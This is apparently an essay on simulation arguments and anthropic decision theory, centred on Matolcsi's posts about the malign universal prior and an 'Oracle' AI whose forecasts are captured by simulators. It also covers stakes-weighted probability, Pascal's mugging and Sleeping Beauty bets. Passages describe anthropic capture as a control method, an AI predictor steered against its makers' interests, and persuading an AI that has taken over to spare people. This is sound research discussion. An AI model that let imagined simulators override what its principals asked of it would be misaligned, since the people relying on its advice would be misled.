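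In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for a possible way to control an AI. If the AI suspects that it is in a simulation, it may behave in whatever way it expects the simulators to reward. In Bostrom's version the AI's builders hope to benefit from this, whereas in the Oracle story somebody else captures their AI.

Matolcsi's later post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, counts resources instead of civilizations. It starts from how little of the universe's usable energy ever powers biological minds in their species' "crucial millennium", the period when a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Call that share $r$. Let $p$ be the chance that a spacefaring civilization simulates such minds at all, and $s$ the share of its resources that it spends on them. If mature civilizations capture most of the usable energy, and a simulated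 mind needs no more of it than a biological one, then

$$\frac{\text{simulated minds}}{\text{original minds}}\approx\frac{p\,s}{r}$$

Matolcsi supposes that $p$ and $s$ are each one in a billion, which makes the numerator $10^{-18}$, and claims that simulated minds would still vastly outnumber original ones. He gives no figure for $r$, but we can make a rough estimate. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A millennium is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime, and eight billion human brains use about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Multiplying these fractions gives $r \approx 5\times10^{-23}$. So even if every star had a civilization in its crucial millennium at some point, simulated minds would outnumber original ones by about 20,000 to 1. If only one star in a billion did, and mature civilizations spread to the rest, the ratio would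 be about 20 trillion to 1.

The assumption about resources is therefore fairly robust. If civilizations never left their home stars but captured most of the light there, the ratio would go back to 20,000 to 1.

The one-in-a-billion chance could mean two things. If each civilization has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of running simulations, then in a large enough universe some will, and the ratio holds. Alternatively, the uncertainty could be about a single fact that applies to all of them, such as whether simulated minds can be conscious. Then there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a world with huge numbers of simulated people, and otherwise the world has none. In that case, someone who doesn't favor worlds merely for containing more people in their situation should assign only a one-in-a-billion probability to being simulated. But someone who favors worlds in proportion to the number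 of such people, a rule called the self-indication assumption, should be almost certain of it. *Probabilities are not the right concept* treats that assumption as generally closer to the truth, but points out that anyone who wants probabilities for such questions must first decide whether to accept it.

### Credences that depend on who is asking

In the Oracle story, as the aliens take over a border planet, a poor farmer there protests, asking why anybody would simulate his life in great detail just to influence the Oracle. The Oracle answers that this would be a valid point from his perspective, if he existed beyond the one sentence it has just heard.

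Suppose there is one original world, a thousand simulations of the whole world, and a million simulations of the Oracle alone. The Oracle can't tell which of these 1,001,001 places it is in, so it is 99.9% confident that it is alone. The farmer knows that he exists, and he exists in only 1,001 of the places, so he gives zero credence to the Oracle being alone. Talking doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the farmer's evidence is his own experience, and a simulation of the Oracle alone can include his words without that experience.

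The farmer and the Oracle would still disagree even if they were equally intelligent. This contradicts the usual assumption that a much better reasoner's forecast is the one people would reach themselves if they were clever enough. Building an Oracle that assumes the people around it exist would not solve the problem. Simulating all of humanity on Earth still takes few resources compared with influencing the future of a universe, and in the example 1,000 of the 1,001 worlds that contain the farmer are simulations.

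Matolcsi applies similar reasoning to himself. He assumes that simulators devote about as many resources to full-Earth simulations as to solipsist ones, and that they are especially curious about how people in young civilizations think about the simulation hypothesis. Few people on Earth spend time on that subject, but it could take up a good part of the solipsist simulations. The shares below are invented, on the assumption that both types contain the same total number of conscious moments.

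| Activity | Share of moments in full-Earth simulations | Share of moments in solipsist simulations | Odds of being in a solipsist one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the simulation hypothesis | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Relaxing on a beach | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 1 |

So a person's credence about what kind of world they live in should rise when they start thinking about the question and fall when they go to the beach. Matolcsi accepts this. He puts his credence that he is in a solipsist simulation or game below 50% when he is at the beach, but thinks he was probably in one while he wrote the post.

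His best guess was that somebody had copied him from a full-Earth simulation to see what ideas he would come up with, and would end all but one of the copies when he finished. A commenter had doubted that a convincing solipsist simulation could take little compute, but in this scenario the full simulation has already supplied the memories. He thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before the end, but he recommended that nobody change what they do because of this.

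These numbers are much less reliable than the ones for resources because they depend on what the simulators find interesting. Simulators who mostly wanted to watch people on beaches would reverse the results in the table. One reader found it natural to ask how likely a particular moment is to be simulated, but still didn't expect to see anything supernatural and said the argument hadn't resolved the confusion.

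### Evidence from inside a simulation

The figures for sunlight and computing power come from observing this world. If this world is a simulation, the world containing the computer may have completely different physics. Energy could be scarce there and simulations hard to run. Accepting the conclusion therefore removes part of the reason for believing it.

Suppose a patient in a drug trial reads in a leaflet that 990 of the 1,000 participants are getting a placebo, and that everyone on the placebo has a leaflet with made-up numbers. The patient can't just conclude that the chance of being on the placebo is 99%, because if they are on it, the 990 is made up. But they also can't consistently both trust the whole leaflet and assume that they are probably on the real drug. They have to give up at least one of those beliefs, and the leaflet doesn't determine which.

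In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom denies that his argument is a version of brain-in-a-vat scepticism. He says it relies on empirical premises about future technology and supports only the claim that one of the three possibilities holds. That modest conclusion withstands the objection fairly well, since it rules out a combination of beliefs without assigning a probability to any of them. The objection is a bigger problem for Matolcsi's ratio. He could reply that the simulators need only live in some large universe where life is possible, not necessarily this one, and that he has no reason to think such universes are rare. That seems fair, but the ratio would then come from a prior over universes instead of measurements of this one.

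The details of a person's life raise a related problem. Nobody's descendants will reproduce the exact pattern of coffee stains on a particular desk, so someone who sees that pattern might conclude that they aren't one of the people their descendants will simulate. The natural reply is that the stains are like a serial number. If original and simulated people all get serial numbers at random, you can't learn which kind you are by reading yours. But this reply assumes that a world in which *these* stains are simulated was about as likely beforehand as one in which they are real, so counting observers still requires a prior.

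Brian Weatherson raised a further worry in 2003. If a person really is flesh and blood and sees a tree, perhaps the tree itself is part of their evidence, and no simulated person shares that evidence. Thomas offers only a tentative response. He also cautions that discovering many simulations would not necessarily raise the odds of being in one, and could even lower them. Simulators might usually prevent simulations inside simulations, because these use up the simulators' computing power. If they do, a person who finds many simulations being run has some evidence of not living in one.

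### Whether rationality requires the count

All of this assumes that an observer who knows how many copies of itself there are, and where, should divide its credence among them in some particular way. Adlam (2024) denies this in *Against Self-Location*. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when one is. In one kind, which she calls superficially self-locating, the uncertainty is really about what the world is like. For example, someone who wakes without an alarm may not know the time, but some biological process determined when they woke, and their credence about the time should reflect what they know about that process.

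Her example of pure self-locating uncertainty comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr Evil receives a credible message that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him, with the same experiences. Even if he knew all the physical facts, he would not know which of the two he is. No process placed him in one body or the other, so there are no facts about such a process for his credence to match.

Adlam argues that neither practical nor epistemic reasons fix a credence here. On the practical side, she argues that the credences people act on when they bet in such cases only encode their goals. The usual epistemic proposal is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. She objects to it by drawing on Bertrand's paradox, in which that rule gives different answers depending on how one describes the possibilities. A similar problem can arise with simulations. Suppose there is one original Oracle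 and one simulated Oracle, whose computer runs every calculation on three processors as a safeguard. Counting programs gives the Oracle a 1/2 chance of being simulated, while counting processors gives it a 3/4 chance.

If Adlam is right, the Oracle may have excellent reasons to believe that a million simulated Oracles exist, but it doesn't have to conclude that it is probably one of them. A drawback is that an Oracle that felt sure of being the original would be no less rational than one with a different view, even though a million others with the same certainty would be wrong. Adlam's position implies that their errors matter only to someone who cares how well the whole group does.

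Adlam's argument also doesn't protect anyone who relies on a predictor that counts simulated observers. The Oracle in the story has a rule for dividing its credence, and the universal prior has one built in. Simulators can exploit either rule, even if rationality doesn't require it. But a designer who accepts her argument can build a predictor with a different rule. One commenter on Matolcsi's post proposed an Oracle that aims to be accurate only for its makers in base reality. Matolcsi agrees that ordinary training won't produce an Oracle like the one in his story, and thinks his argument has little relevance in the near term.

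### Knowing what the simulators want

Several commenters objected that the Oracle knows nothing about the simulators, so for every simulator who would reward a concession, another might reward a war. One commenter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and promises an unimaginably large reward or threatens an equally extreme punishment. An agent that takes such offers seriously will soon lose everything it has.

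In the Oracle's case, perfect ignorance really would restore the ordinary advice. Suppose that half of the intervening simulators favor each side. Both forecasts move toward 50%, but war stays ahead by $0.7(1-w)$, however large $w$ gets. The trouble is that the balance has to be nearly exact. If $t$ is the share of simulators who favor concession minus the share who favor war, concession comes out ahead when

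$$t>\frac{0.7\,(1-w)}{w}$$

With $w=0.99$, the right-hand side is about 0.007. A split of 50.4% to 49.6% would be enough to reverse the Oracle's advice.

Matolcsi's reply relies on this kind of slight imbalance. He admits that the Oracle's guess about which values are more common is speculative, but he expects a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power to learn at least something about how simulators' values are distributed, perhaps by running its own simulations. A critic answered that being in a simulation is about equally good evidence for almost every set of values, because agents with very different goals all have reasons to acquire computing power. The critic thought working out the distribution would be nearly impossible.

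The other part of Matolcsi's reply doesn't require knowing the distribution in advance. Whatever simulators want, they all have an interest in a civilization handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and provides it. That proposal has no equally natural opposite to cancel it. This argument seems a good answer to the claim that every action is as likely to please the simulators as its reverse, but the Oracle can't use it to decide whether to recommend a war.

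### Infinite universes

The counting so far assumes that there are finitely many people. If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many original people and infinitely many simulated ones, and then their ratio has no definite value. If we list one original person, then a thousand simulated people, and repeat this pattern forever, originals make up 1 in 1,001. If we instead list a thousand originals before each simulated person, originals make up 1,000 in 1,001, even though both lists contain the same people. Counting outward from a point in space would pick out one order, but this doesn't work across separate universes, because there is no distance between them.

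The usual remedy is a measure, which gives each moment of each observer's life a weight so that all the weights add up to 1. Matolcsi describes one that starts from the idea that every universe a program can compute exists. Each universe gets a weight according to its complexity, and so does each moment within it:

$$\text{weight}(\text{universe }u,\ \text{moment }m)\ \propto\ 2^{-K(u)}\times2^{-K(m\mid u)}$$

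This approach is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The second factor is necessary because a single simple universe could contain infinitely many observers, and if they all counted equally, the total would be infinite again.

Matolcsi points out that predicting with these weights amounts to using the universal prior again, with the second factor as the pointer. His simulators win by running a very large number of simulations in a big universe. Christiano's may need only one simulation, if they live in a simple universe and put it somewhere easy to describe. As far as Matolcsi can tell, the arguments are otherwise the same.

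He concludes that the questions Christiano's critics focused on are mostly a distraction. His argument doesn't require life to arise in an extremely simple world, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. It also doesn't require the universal prior to be computable, because the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what exists. One commenter, who later changed his mind about the malign prior argument, agreed that this argument correctly generalized the original, but thought it also showed that the original had never rested on reliable calculations.

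The questions about program length are harder to avoid, because weighting observers can reverse a result that seems secure from counting them. In the estimate above, simulations used about $10^{-18}$ of the available resources. If weight were spread in proportion to resources, they would have about $10^{-18}$ of their universe's weight, which is the weight of a single 60-bit pointer. A real crucial millennium that could be picked out in 50 bits would outweigh all of them by about a thousand to one. *Probabilities are not the right concept* concedes in a footnote that the real period may have an unusually short description, but guesses that the rest of space and time has far more weight, so that turning a small part of it into simulations would be enough. The simulators could also put their simulations next to something easy to describe, but both replies again depend on program lengths.

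Some theories of the far future predict that random motion will occasionally assemble a working brain, complete with false memories, and that over infinite time these "Boltzmann brains" will vastly outnumber ordinary people. One clear attraction of the universal prior is that, in Matolcsi's view, it gives them very little weight. Matolcsi expects any satisfactory measure to do the same.

But he finds the weighting of moments very strange. A friend who believes in it once told him that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe was "a great benefit to our souls", because it made our experiences easier to point to. A commenter replied that humans don't hold the record, since particles from space arrive with at least 100,000 times the energy that the Large Hadron Collider reaches. The weighting would still be strange for any landmark that people really could build.

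Matolcsi says that giving up utilitarianism wouldn't remove the need for weights, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that infinities are a problem for every ethical theory. One commenter thought people have to choose the weights, much as they choose their values, although mathematical facts might make some choices far more natural than others. Another doubted that any coherent measure exists in the most general case, which would ruin expected values along with probabilities. Matolcsi finds it plausible that an objective measure exists and that people could discover it. Even then, he says, nobody should base decisions on the raw probabilities, because simulators could still change them by creating more copies of the person deciding.

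## Deciding by stakes instead of raw probability

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi concludes that "probabilities are cursed in general, only expected values are real". An action's expected value is the average of what it would achieve in each situation a person might be in, weighted by the probability of each situation. He thinks the people in the Oracle story asked the wrong question, because they wanted a good outcome and a decision can do far more good or harm in a real crisis than in a simulated one.

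To see how expected values include this difference, suppose a person is choosing between actions A and B. Situation $i$ has a raw probability $p_i$, and its stakes $s_i$ are the difference in value there between the better action and the worse one. A has the higher expected value exactly when

$$\sum_{i:\,A\text{ better}}p_i s_i\ >\ \sum_{i:\,B\text{ better}}p_i s_i$$

Dividing by the total gives each situation a stakes-weighted probability:

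$$q_i=\frac{p_i s_i}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

The person should choose A if the situations where A is better have more than half of this weight.

Suppose base reality has a raw probability of 0.001 and stakes of a million, while simulations have a raw probability of 0.999 and stakes of 1. The stakes-weighted probability of base reality is then

$$\frac{0.001\times 1{,}000{,}000}{0.001\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.999\times 1}=\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000.999}\approx 0.999$$

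Weighting by stakes would reverse the Oracle's advice. If every simulation rewards concession and the figures for a real crisis are the same as before, the raw probability of the President's approval is 0.0009 after a war and 0.9992 after a concession. The stakes-weighted probabilities favor war, at about 0.90 after a war and 0.20 after a concession.

The weighted figure depends on the decision as well as the evidence. If the only question is whether lunch will taste good, the stakes are about the same in a simulation as outside it, and the weighted figure for base reality returns to 0.001. So 0.999 isn't a better estimate of whether the person is simulated. One commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* argued that ordinary expected-value reasoning already ignores worlds where nothing can be achieved, because the utilities there are zero, and saw no reason to abandon probabilities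 on that account. This seems right, since $p_i$ is still in the formula. The stakes argument shows that people shouldn't act on $p_i$ alone, which is a weaker claim than Matolcsi's slogan.

### A bet on a message in the sky

Although Matolcsi thought he might well see a message of thanks in the sky, he says he would refuse a $100 bet on it from a friend. Money is worthless to a copy that is about to end, and in a small simulation run for fun it can only affect the game. It is worth more in a simulation of the whole Earth, where people really suffer and enjoy things, and far more in base reality, where he could spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction.

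The following numbers are invented.

| Situation | Raw probability | Message? | Value of $100 | Stakes-weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that ends soon | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Copy that ends soon | 0.3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation run as a game | 0.1 | Yes | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Simulation of the whole Earth | 0.199 | No | 100 | 0.02 |
| Base reality | 0.001 | No | 1,000,000 | 0.98 |

The message has a raw probability of 0.5 but a stakes-weighted probability of about 1 in 10,000. Matolcsi should therefore refuse to bet on it at even odds, and he should still refuse if the friend offers 10,000 to 1.

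He treats every decision as a kind of bet, including decisions about what to feel. If he sits staring at the sky after publishing, the copies of him that are about to end get a little extra satisfaction, but the copy that continues wastes time.

Weighting by stakes can also change conclusions unrelated to simulations. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi (2026) disagrees with people who say that 80 years without a nuclear war are weak evidence that such wars are rare, because most of us wouldn't be alive to notice one. He expects that civilization would recover from a nuclear war and still spread to the stars, so decisions in worlds that have had one matter about as much as decisions in worlds that haven't.

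Suppose that under one theory, half of all worlds like ours would have had a nuclear war by now, killing 90% of people, and under another, almost none would. If we count people, 91% of those alive under the first theory would see a peaceful history, so seeing one is only weak evidence for the second theory. If we instead weight worlds by what is at stake in them, a peaceful history has a probability of only 50% under the first theory, so it favors the second by 2 to 1.

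### Why small simulations have little influence

Simulators with a fixed budget can run a thousand simulations for every real case, or a million that are each a thousandth of the size. Running the smaller ones raises the raw probability of being in a simulation from about 0.999 to 0.999999. But if each smaller simulation also has a thousandth as much at stake, the total at stake in the simulations doesn't change, and base reality's share of the decision weight stays at 0.999.

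This is why weighting by stakes prevents simulators from influencing the decision just by making more copies, which is easy. They also have to put something of value at stake. But if they could run a million simulations per real case without reducing the stakes in each, the simulations would have half the weight. Base reality dominates only as long as the real decision affects much more than all the simulations combined.

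The benefits of short-term help may add up across simulations. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, discusses the view that nearly all the good people can do comes from influencing the far future. If many short-lived simulations of our period exist, someone who helps a neighbor today also does so in each simulation that contains a copy of them, but a plan for the next billion years achieves nothing in a simulation that ends next week. Tomasik suggests asking how many indistinguishable copies of you there are and what fraction of them are simulated, rather than whether you are simulated. He concludes that such simulations somewhat raise the importance of short-term help relative to shaping the far future.

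For a rough illustration, suppose civilizations spend a millionth of their resources on simulating people in our period. Improving one life in a billion, in every simulation, then improves the use of about $10^{-15}$ of all the resources those civilizations will ever have. Long-term work is still better if it raises the chance of a good future by more than that. Many projects might do so, but the advantage of long-term work is much smaller than it would be without the simulations.

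### Simulators who can pay

Some simulators could put a lot at stake by running a simulation the size of a galaxy, or by promising the people inside a small one a reward in the outside world. In the original example, if one simulation in 1,000 offers a reward worth a million, those simulations contribute $0.000999\times 1{,}000{,}000=999$ to the total, against 1,000 for base reality, so they get about half of the decision weight. If every simulation offered that much, base reality's share would fall back to 0.001.

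Matolcsi acknowledges that decisions in big simulations can matter more than decisions in a small base reality. He replies that even more is at stake in the base reality of any universe rich enough for simulators to offer such rewards, so people can ignore the complication as a first approximation. This reply works if people like us also make decisions in that base reality, but it works less well if the simulators live in a vast universe and civilizations like ours arise only in small ones. Simulators with a trillion galaxies could give a billionth of them, a thousand galaxies, to a civilization that would otherwise control one.

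He doesn't think being influenced by such an offer is a failure. In his terms, simulators who change someone's decision by making many tiny copies have hacked it. If they instead provide a large world or a real reward, they have offered a fair deal, which the person should take into account. He says he would like to make deals with simulators that give humanity its fair share, whereas the people in the Oracle story gave up territory for one favorable observation. Humans might make such offers too. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) is about using simulation arguments or trade with other possible worlds to persuade an AI that has taken over to leave people alive.

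The difference between a hack and a fair deal depends on whether the simulators would deliver the reward. Someone who is only reasoning about possible simulators can't see a contract or a reward, so they have to estimate how many simulators would make the offer, how many would keep their word, and what behavior they would reward. Matolcsi's critics doubted that even a superintelligent AI could work out what simulators want, and the same doubt applies to these estimates.

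Weighting by stakes can also leave a person open to threats. Simulators who would torture a galaxy of people if the person refuses raise the stakes just as much as simulators who would reward a galaxy of people if the person agrees. An expected-value calculation treats preventing the harm like obtaining the benefit, so it may recommend giving in. To avoid this, the person needs a separate policy of refusing extortion.

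### Who sets the weights

In the comments on the 2024 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Matolcsi was still using the concept Matolcsi had called cursed. To calculate an expected value, a person assigns a credence to each world and multiplies it by the action's impact there. Ngo said the prior over worlds is the cursed part, and expected values depend on it as much as probabilities do.

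The earlier arithmetic supports him. If changing the universal machine makes the programs for base reality 20 bits longer relative to those for the simulations, the change cancels the factor of a million from the stakes, and base reality's share falls from 0.999 to about 0.001.

Matolcsi answered that a person can identify the beings whose decisions correlate with their own, estimate the impact of each decision and add up the results. Ngo thought this still relied on a choice of weights. Many Boltzmann brains are exact copies of your brain, so similarity alone gives you no reason to leave them out, and you would have to say something about the universes they are in. On the view Ngo prefers, you are in many places at once, and there is no fact about which one you are really in. How much you care about your influence in each place depends on something like a negotiation between different parts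 of your mind. Copies that can affect the world around them become more central to who you are.

They still disagreed about whether the weights are objective, as Matolcsi thought they might be, or chosen, as Ngo thought. Ngo admitted that his view doesn't explain why expecting to see something feels so real. The two main complaints are compatible, because stakes-weighting makes low-effort manipulation harder once someone has a set of weights but doesn't tell them which weights to have.

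Ngo's point is harder to avoid if the world is infinite. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) argues that if the world already contains infinitely many happy and sad people, theories that add up value threaten to make every action equally good. Without a measure, expected values are therefore no better defined than probabilities.

Matolcsi also conceded a point that counts against his slogan. When he said that Boltzmann brains "probably" have little weight, he meant that the subject is confusing and he might be mistaken. He distinguished this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about where one is, and didn't know how to talk without the first kind. Stakes seem unable to replace it, because how much depends on an argument doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

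By 2026 Matolcsi had moved most of the way to Ngo's position. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* denies that some worlds are objectively more real than others and treats the weights as measures of how much a person cares about each world. He calls the framework Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. The person cares about several distributions over worlds and moments, and each distribution has a weight that limits how much value it can contribute. Suppose a distribution over all of space and time in our universe has a weight of 2%. Filling a further thousandth of it with happy lives adds 0.00002 to the person's total. The limit stays at 2% even if astronomers discover 100 times as many stars as they thought existed.

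One of Matolcsi's examples has two equally plausible theories of physics. Both posit a million worlds, each with a different value of some constant. On theory A every world can support life, and on theory B only one can, though the theory doesn't predict which. Counting observers makes B about a million times less likely than A. But he also cares about how good life is on average in the worlds where B is true. Under one set of made-up weights, he would bet as if B had a probability of about 8%.

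That is a more sensible answer than one in a million, but it comes from deciding what to care about. Someone with other concerns would bet differently given the same physics. Matolcsi worries about this and says he could adjust the weights in many puzzles until he got the answer he wanted.

### Pascal's mugging

The commenter's comparison to Pascal's mugging applies even more to the proposed remedy than to the Oracle's reasoning. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a huge reward makes almost no difference to a forecast of what the Oracle will observe, but it can make a large difference to a decision that multiplies probabilities by stakes. If a stranger asks for five dollars and has a $10^{-12}$ chance of delivering something worth $10^{20}$ times as much, the offer's expected value is 100 million times its cost.

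The commenter answered that agents who accept such offers wouldn't survive. People don't hand over the five dollars in real life, and the commenter expected AI companies to train the tendency out of their models long before the models became superhuman. These are good reasons not to build such an agent, but they don't show where its calculation goes wrong.

The limits in OSAC are a more direct answer. If a set of worlds has 1 in 20,000 of a person's total weight, an infinite reward in those worlds can't raise their influence above that share. Matolcsi uses this against Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is enough reason to live as a believer. He doesn't think there is a proper probability that Jesus rose from the dead, but if pressed he would say 1 in 20,000. That figure reflects how much of his influence depends on acting as if a religion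 were true. It already takes stakes into account, so nobody should multiply it by the value of heaven.

A limit stops the stranger from winning by naming a larger number, but the offer may still look good. Suppose five dollars spent well elsewhere would achieve $10^{-15}$ of everything a person could ever want. If paying the stranger has a $10^{-12}$ chance of achieving all of it, paying looks a thousand times better. To justify refusing, the person needs a separate reason to think the stranger's chance of delivering is below $10^{-15}$.

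### Acting as if outside a simulation

*Probabilities are not the right concept* promised an argument for mostly acting as if the world is material and we are not in a simulation. The part about simulations relies on stakes. Even if most copies of a person are simulated, the original's decisions come at a crucial time in history and affect whole galaxies. Matolcsi describes this as Pascal's Wager in reverse, since the gods almost certainly exist but the stakes are higher if they don't. He argues much the same about the idea that aliens are already here and keep us in a kind of zoo. If they do, we could do little about the long-term future, so anyone who wants to improve it can largely ignore the possibility.

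That leaves simulations with real influence. Matolcsi thinks some simulators want to learn which civilizations would be worth trading with. People in such a simulation should avoid extinction, keep control of their future and show that they would be good trading partners, which is also roughly what they should do in base reality. He would also have them take extra care not to destroy other species and cultures. If the advice is the same in both cases, people can follow it without knowing which case has more weight.

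This argument needs fewer numbers than the one from stakes, but it relies on a guess about why simulators run influential simulations. Matolcsi expects all simulators to want power handed over to an AI. If they offered large rewards for this, that would be a reason to give up control. Matolcsi's advice to keep control therefore assumes that manipulators offer little and that most of the large rewards come from trading partners.

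In the part of *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* about a material world, Matolcsi allocates only about 0.1% of his care to worlds based on how mathematically simple their laws are. He could just as well weight worlds by how dramatic they are. But the world he sees appears to run on simple laws and isn't very dramatic. To influence a dramatic world from here, he needs a story such as a deity in that world having made ours to choose successors.

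He gives stories like this the same 0.1%, then divides by four because they seem contrived, which leaves 0.025%. The share of his influence that comes from worlds he values for reasons other than simplicity is then

$$\frac{0.999\times 0.025\%}{0.1\%+0.999\times 0.025\%}\approx 20\%$$

He lowers this to 10% because the present seems unusually important only if the world is roughly what it appears to be, and then to 1% because nobody knows what would help the other worlds. He recommends becoming wiser and more virtuous for the sake of those worlds, and perhaps calling one's grandparents a bit more often.

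The 0.1% hardly matters because it appears in both parts of the calculation and cancels out. The cancellation assumes that beings in strange worlds are about as interested in simple physics as Matolcsi is. When a commenter asked why the two numbers should be related, he answered that both reflect how odd it is to give simple physics special value. This is a reasonable guess, but the 20% would be much higher if such beings were much more interested in simple physics than he is.

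### What a selfish agent is left with

All of this assumes impartial, scope-sensitive values, meaning everyone's welfare counts and helping many more people is much better. Matolcsi says in a footnote that without this assumption the theory "kind of goes haywire". Someone who thought saving a million planets was no better than saving one would have no reason to give base reality stakes of a million.

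Weighting by stakes changes nothing for a person who cares only about how pleasant their next hour will be. An hour in a simulation that takes little compute can feel the same as an hour in base reality, so the stakes are equal and base reality's share of the decision weight stays at 0.001. Simulators can influence this person as easily as they influence the Oracle, which forecasts only its own observations.

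Matolcsi says he has no really good answers for selfish people, and suggests that they reconsider whether they want to be selfish. He doubts that it makes sense to care about "this me" and not the other copies. He accepts a kind of selfishness that resembles extreme nationalism, where people care about others according to how similar they are, with their own copies near the top. His best guess is that a selfish person should help humanity keep control of the future, bargain for a personal share of the wealth, and perhaps spend some of it on happy simulations of their earlier self. This is fairly close to his advice for everyone else, but it only appeals to people who count those simulations as themselves.

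Matolcsi is sad that more loving kinds of partial concern also seem to become incoherent. A parent who mainly wants their child to be happy has about as much at stake in a detailed simulation as in base reality, so weighting by stakes doesn't restore the ordinary advice for them either.

To get it back, the parent would need a reason to reject the raw probability of 0.999 itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the argument that rationality requires people to give negligible credence to scenarios in which their experiences deceive them, and that a simulation seems to be such a scenario. If that is right, base reality has a high probability from the start, whatever a person values. But Schwarz calls the argument a little too quick, because David Chalmers has argued that our everyday beliefs about ourselves and our surroundings could still be true in a simulation.

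## Why bets and scores do not recover a unique probability

Weighting by stakes multiplies a raw probability, such as 0.999 for being simulated, by a measure of the stakes. If a person's choices depend on both numbers, recovering the probability is harder, because an observer who sees only the choices has to separate the two. The traditional way to find someone's credence is to offer them a bet.

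In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) describe a bet on a claim $A$ as having a price $C$ and paying a prize $S$ if $A$ is true. The bet is fair for a person who is willing to either buy or sell it. If $C/S$ is the same for all of the person's fair bets on $A$, that ratio is their betting rate, which the betting interpretation takes to be their credence. Matolcsi gives the example of a 37% chance of rain, from a forecast he trusts. He would bet on rain at 30% odds but not at 40%, so a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains is worth 37 cents to him.

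*On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* says that people commonly read Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, as defining probability through behavior in real or imagined bets. Matolcsi is sympathetic to this definition because he finds that asking what to do often clears up disputes about what a word means. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he tries money, pleasant experiences and a distant happy planet as prizes. Bets on rain work with any of these prizes, but each prize gives strange answers to some other question.

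### Bets for money

We could test whether someone's credence in hyperinflation over the next ten years is above about 10% by asking whether they would prefer a dollar if it doesn't happen or ten dollars if it does. But ten dollars won't buy much during hyperinflation. Suppose the person's credence is exactly 10%, and they expect hyperinflation to destroy 99% of a dollar's value. In today's money, the ten-dollar offer has an expected value of 1 cent and the one-dollar offer 90 cents. The person would be indifferent only if the payment for hyperinflation rose to $900, which would make their credence look like about 0.1%.

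In general, let $\pi$ be a person's credence in an event, $v_1$ the value of the prize to them if the event happens, and $v_0$ its value if it doesn't. Their bets will imply a probability of

$$\hat p=\frac{\pi v_1}{\pi v_1+(1-\pi)v_0}$$

For any credence strictly between 0 and 1, this equals $\pi$ only if the prize is worth the same in both cases.

Paying the winner in bread would fix the problem with hyperinflation. But the value of money also depends on what the bettor can achieve with it. Matolcsi points out that the number of alien civilizations affects how much of the universe humanity can expect to get, and so how much a utilitarian can achieve by spending a dollar on AI safety. Suppose the utilitarian has a credence of 1/2 that aliens will take half of the resources humanity would otherwise get, and thinks a dollar would then achieve half as much. The formula gives 1/3 for that outcome,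 and no price index can correct for the difference in what a dollar achieves.

### Chocolate and Sleeping Beauty

An experience such as eating chocolate may be a better prize for defining probability. An event then has a probability of 10% for Matolcsi if he is indifferent between getting a piece of chocolate when it happens and getting one when a random number generator produces a number below 0.10. He thinks Christiano has used a similar definition for the probability of being in a simulation. Chocolate tastes about the same whatever happens to prices, so this definition avoids the hyperinflation problem. The new difficulty is how to treat experiences that people repeat and forget.

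Matolcsi illustrates it with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly, once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. In the tails case, a drug makes her forget the first waking before the second. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes up. Some people say 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

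Consider a money bet first. At each waking, Beauty can risk $1 on heads to win $x$ dollars. If the coin lands heads, she wins once. If it lands tails, she loses twice. Judged before the experiment, the bet breaks even when

$$\tfrac12 x-\tfrac12\times 2=0$$

so $x=2$. Someone who risks $1 to win $2 breaks even on an event with a probability of 1/3, so that is her betting rate.

The prize can also be chocolate instead of money. At each waking, she chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a fresh random number is below $p$. If eating two identical pieces and forgetting one is exactly twice as good as eating one, the first option is worth $1/2$ and the second is worth $p/2+2p/2=3p/2$, so she is indifferent when $p=1/3$.

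But suppose that repeating an identical experience adds nothing. After tails, what matters is then whether she gets at least one piece, which has a probability of $1-(1-p)^2$. Indifference now requires

$$\frac12=\frac p2+\frac{1-(1-p)^2}{2}$$

This simplifies to $p^2-3p+1=0$, so $p=(3-\sqrt5)/2$, or about 0.382. Matolcsi's intuition is that the second piece adds some value, but less than the first, so his probability of heads is between 0.333 and 0.382. If the second piece is worth half as much as the first, the probability is $3-\sqrt7$, or about 0.354.

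Someone who places no value on repeating an experience still doesn't get 1/2, because the researchers draw a new random number at each waking, which gives her two chances of chocolate after tails. If they drew one number for the whole experiment and used it at both wakings, she would get chocolate with probability $p$ whichever way the coin landed, and $p$ would be 1/2.

| How the bet works | Implied probability of heads |
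|---|---|
| Money at every waking, and the amounts add up | 0.333 |
| Chocolate at every waking, repeats count fully | 0.333 |
| Chocolate at every waking, repeats count half | 0.354 |
| Chocolate at every waking, repeats count for nothing | 0.382 |
| As in the previous row, but with one random number for both wakings | 0.5 |
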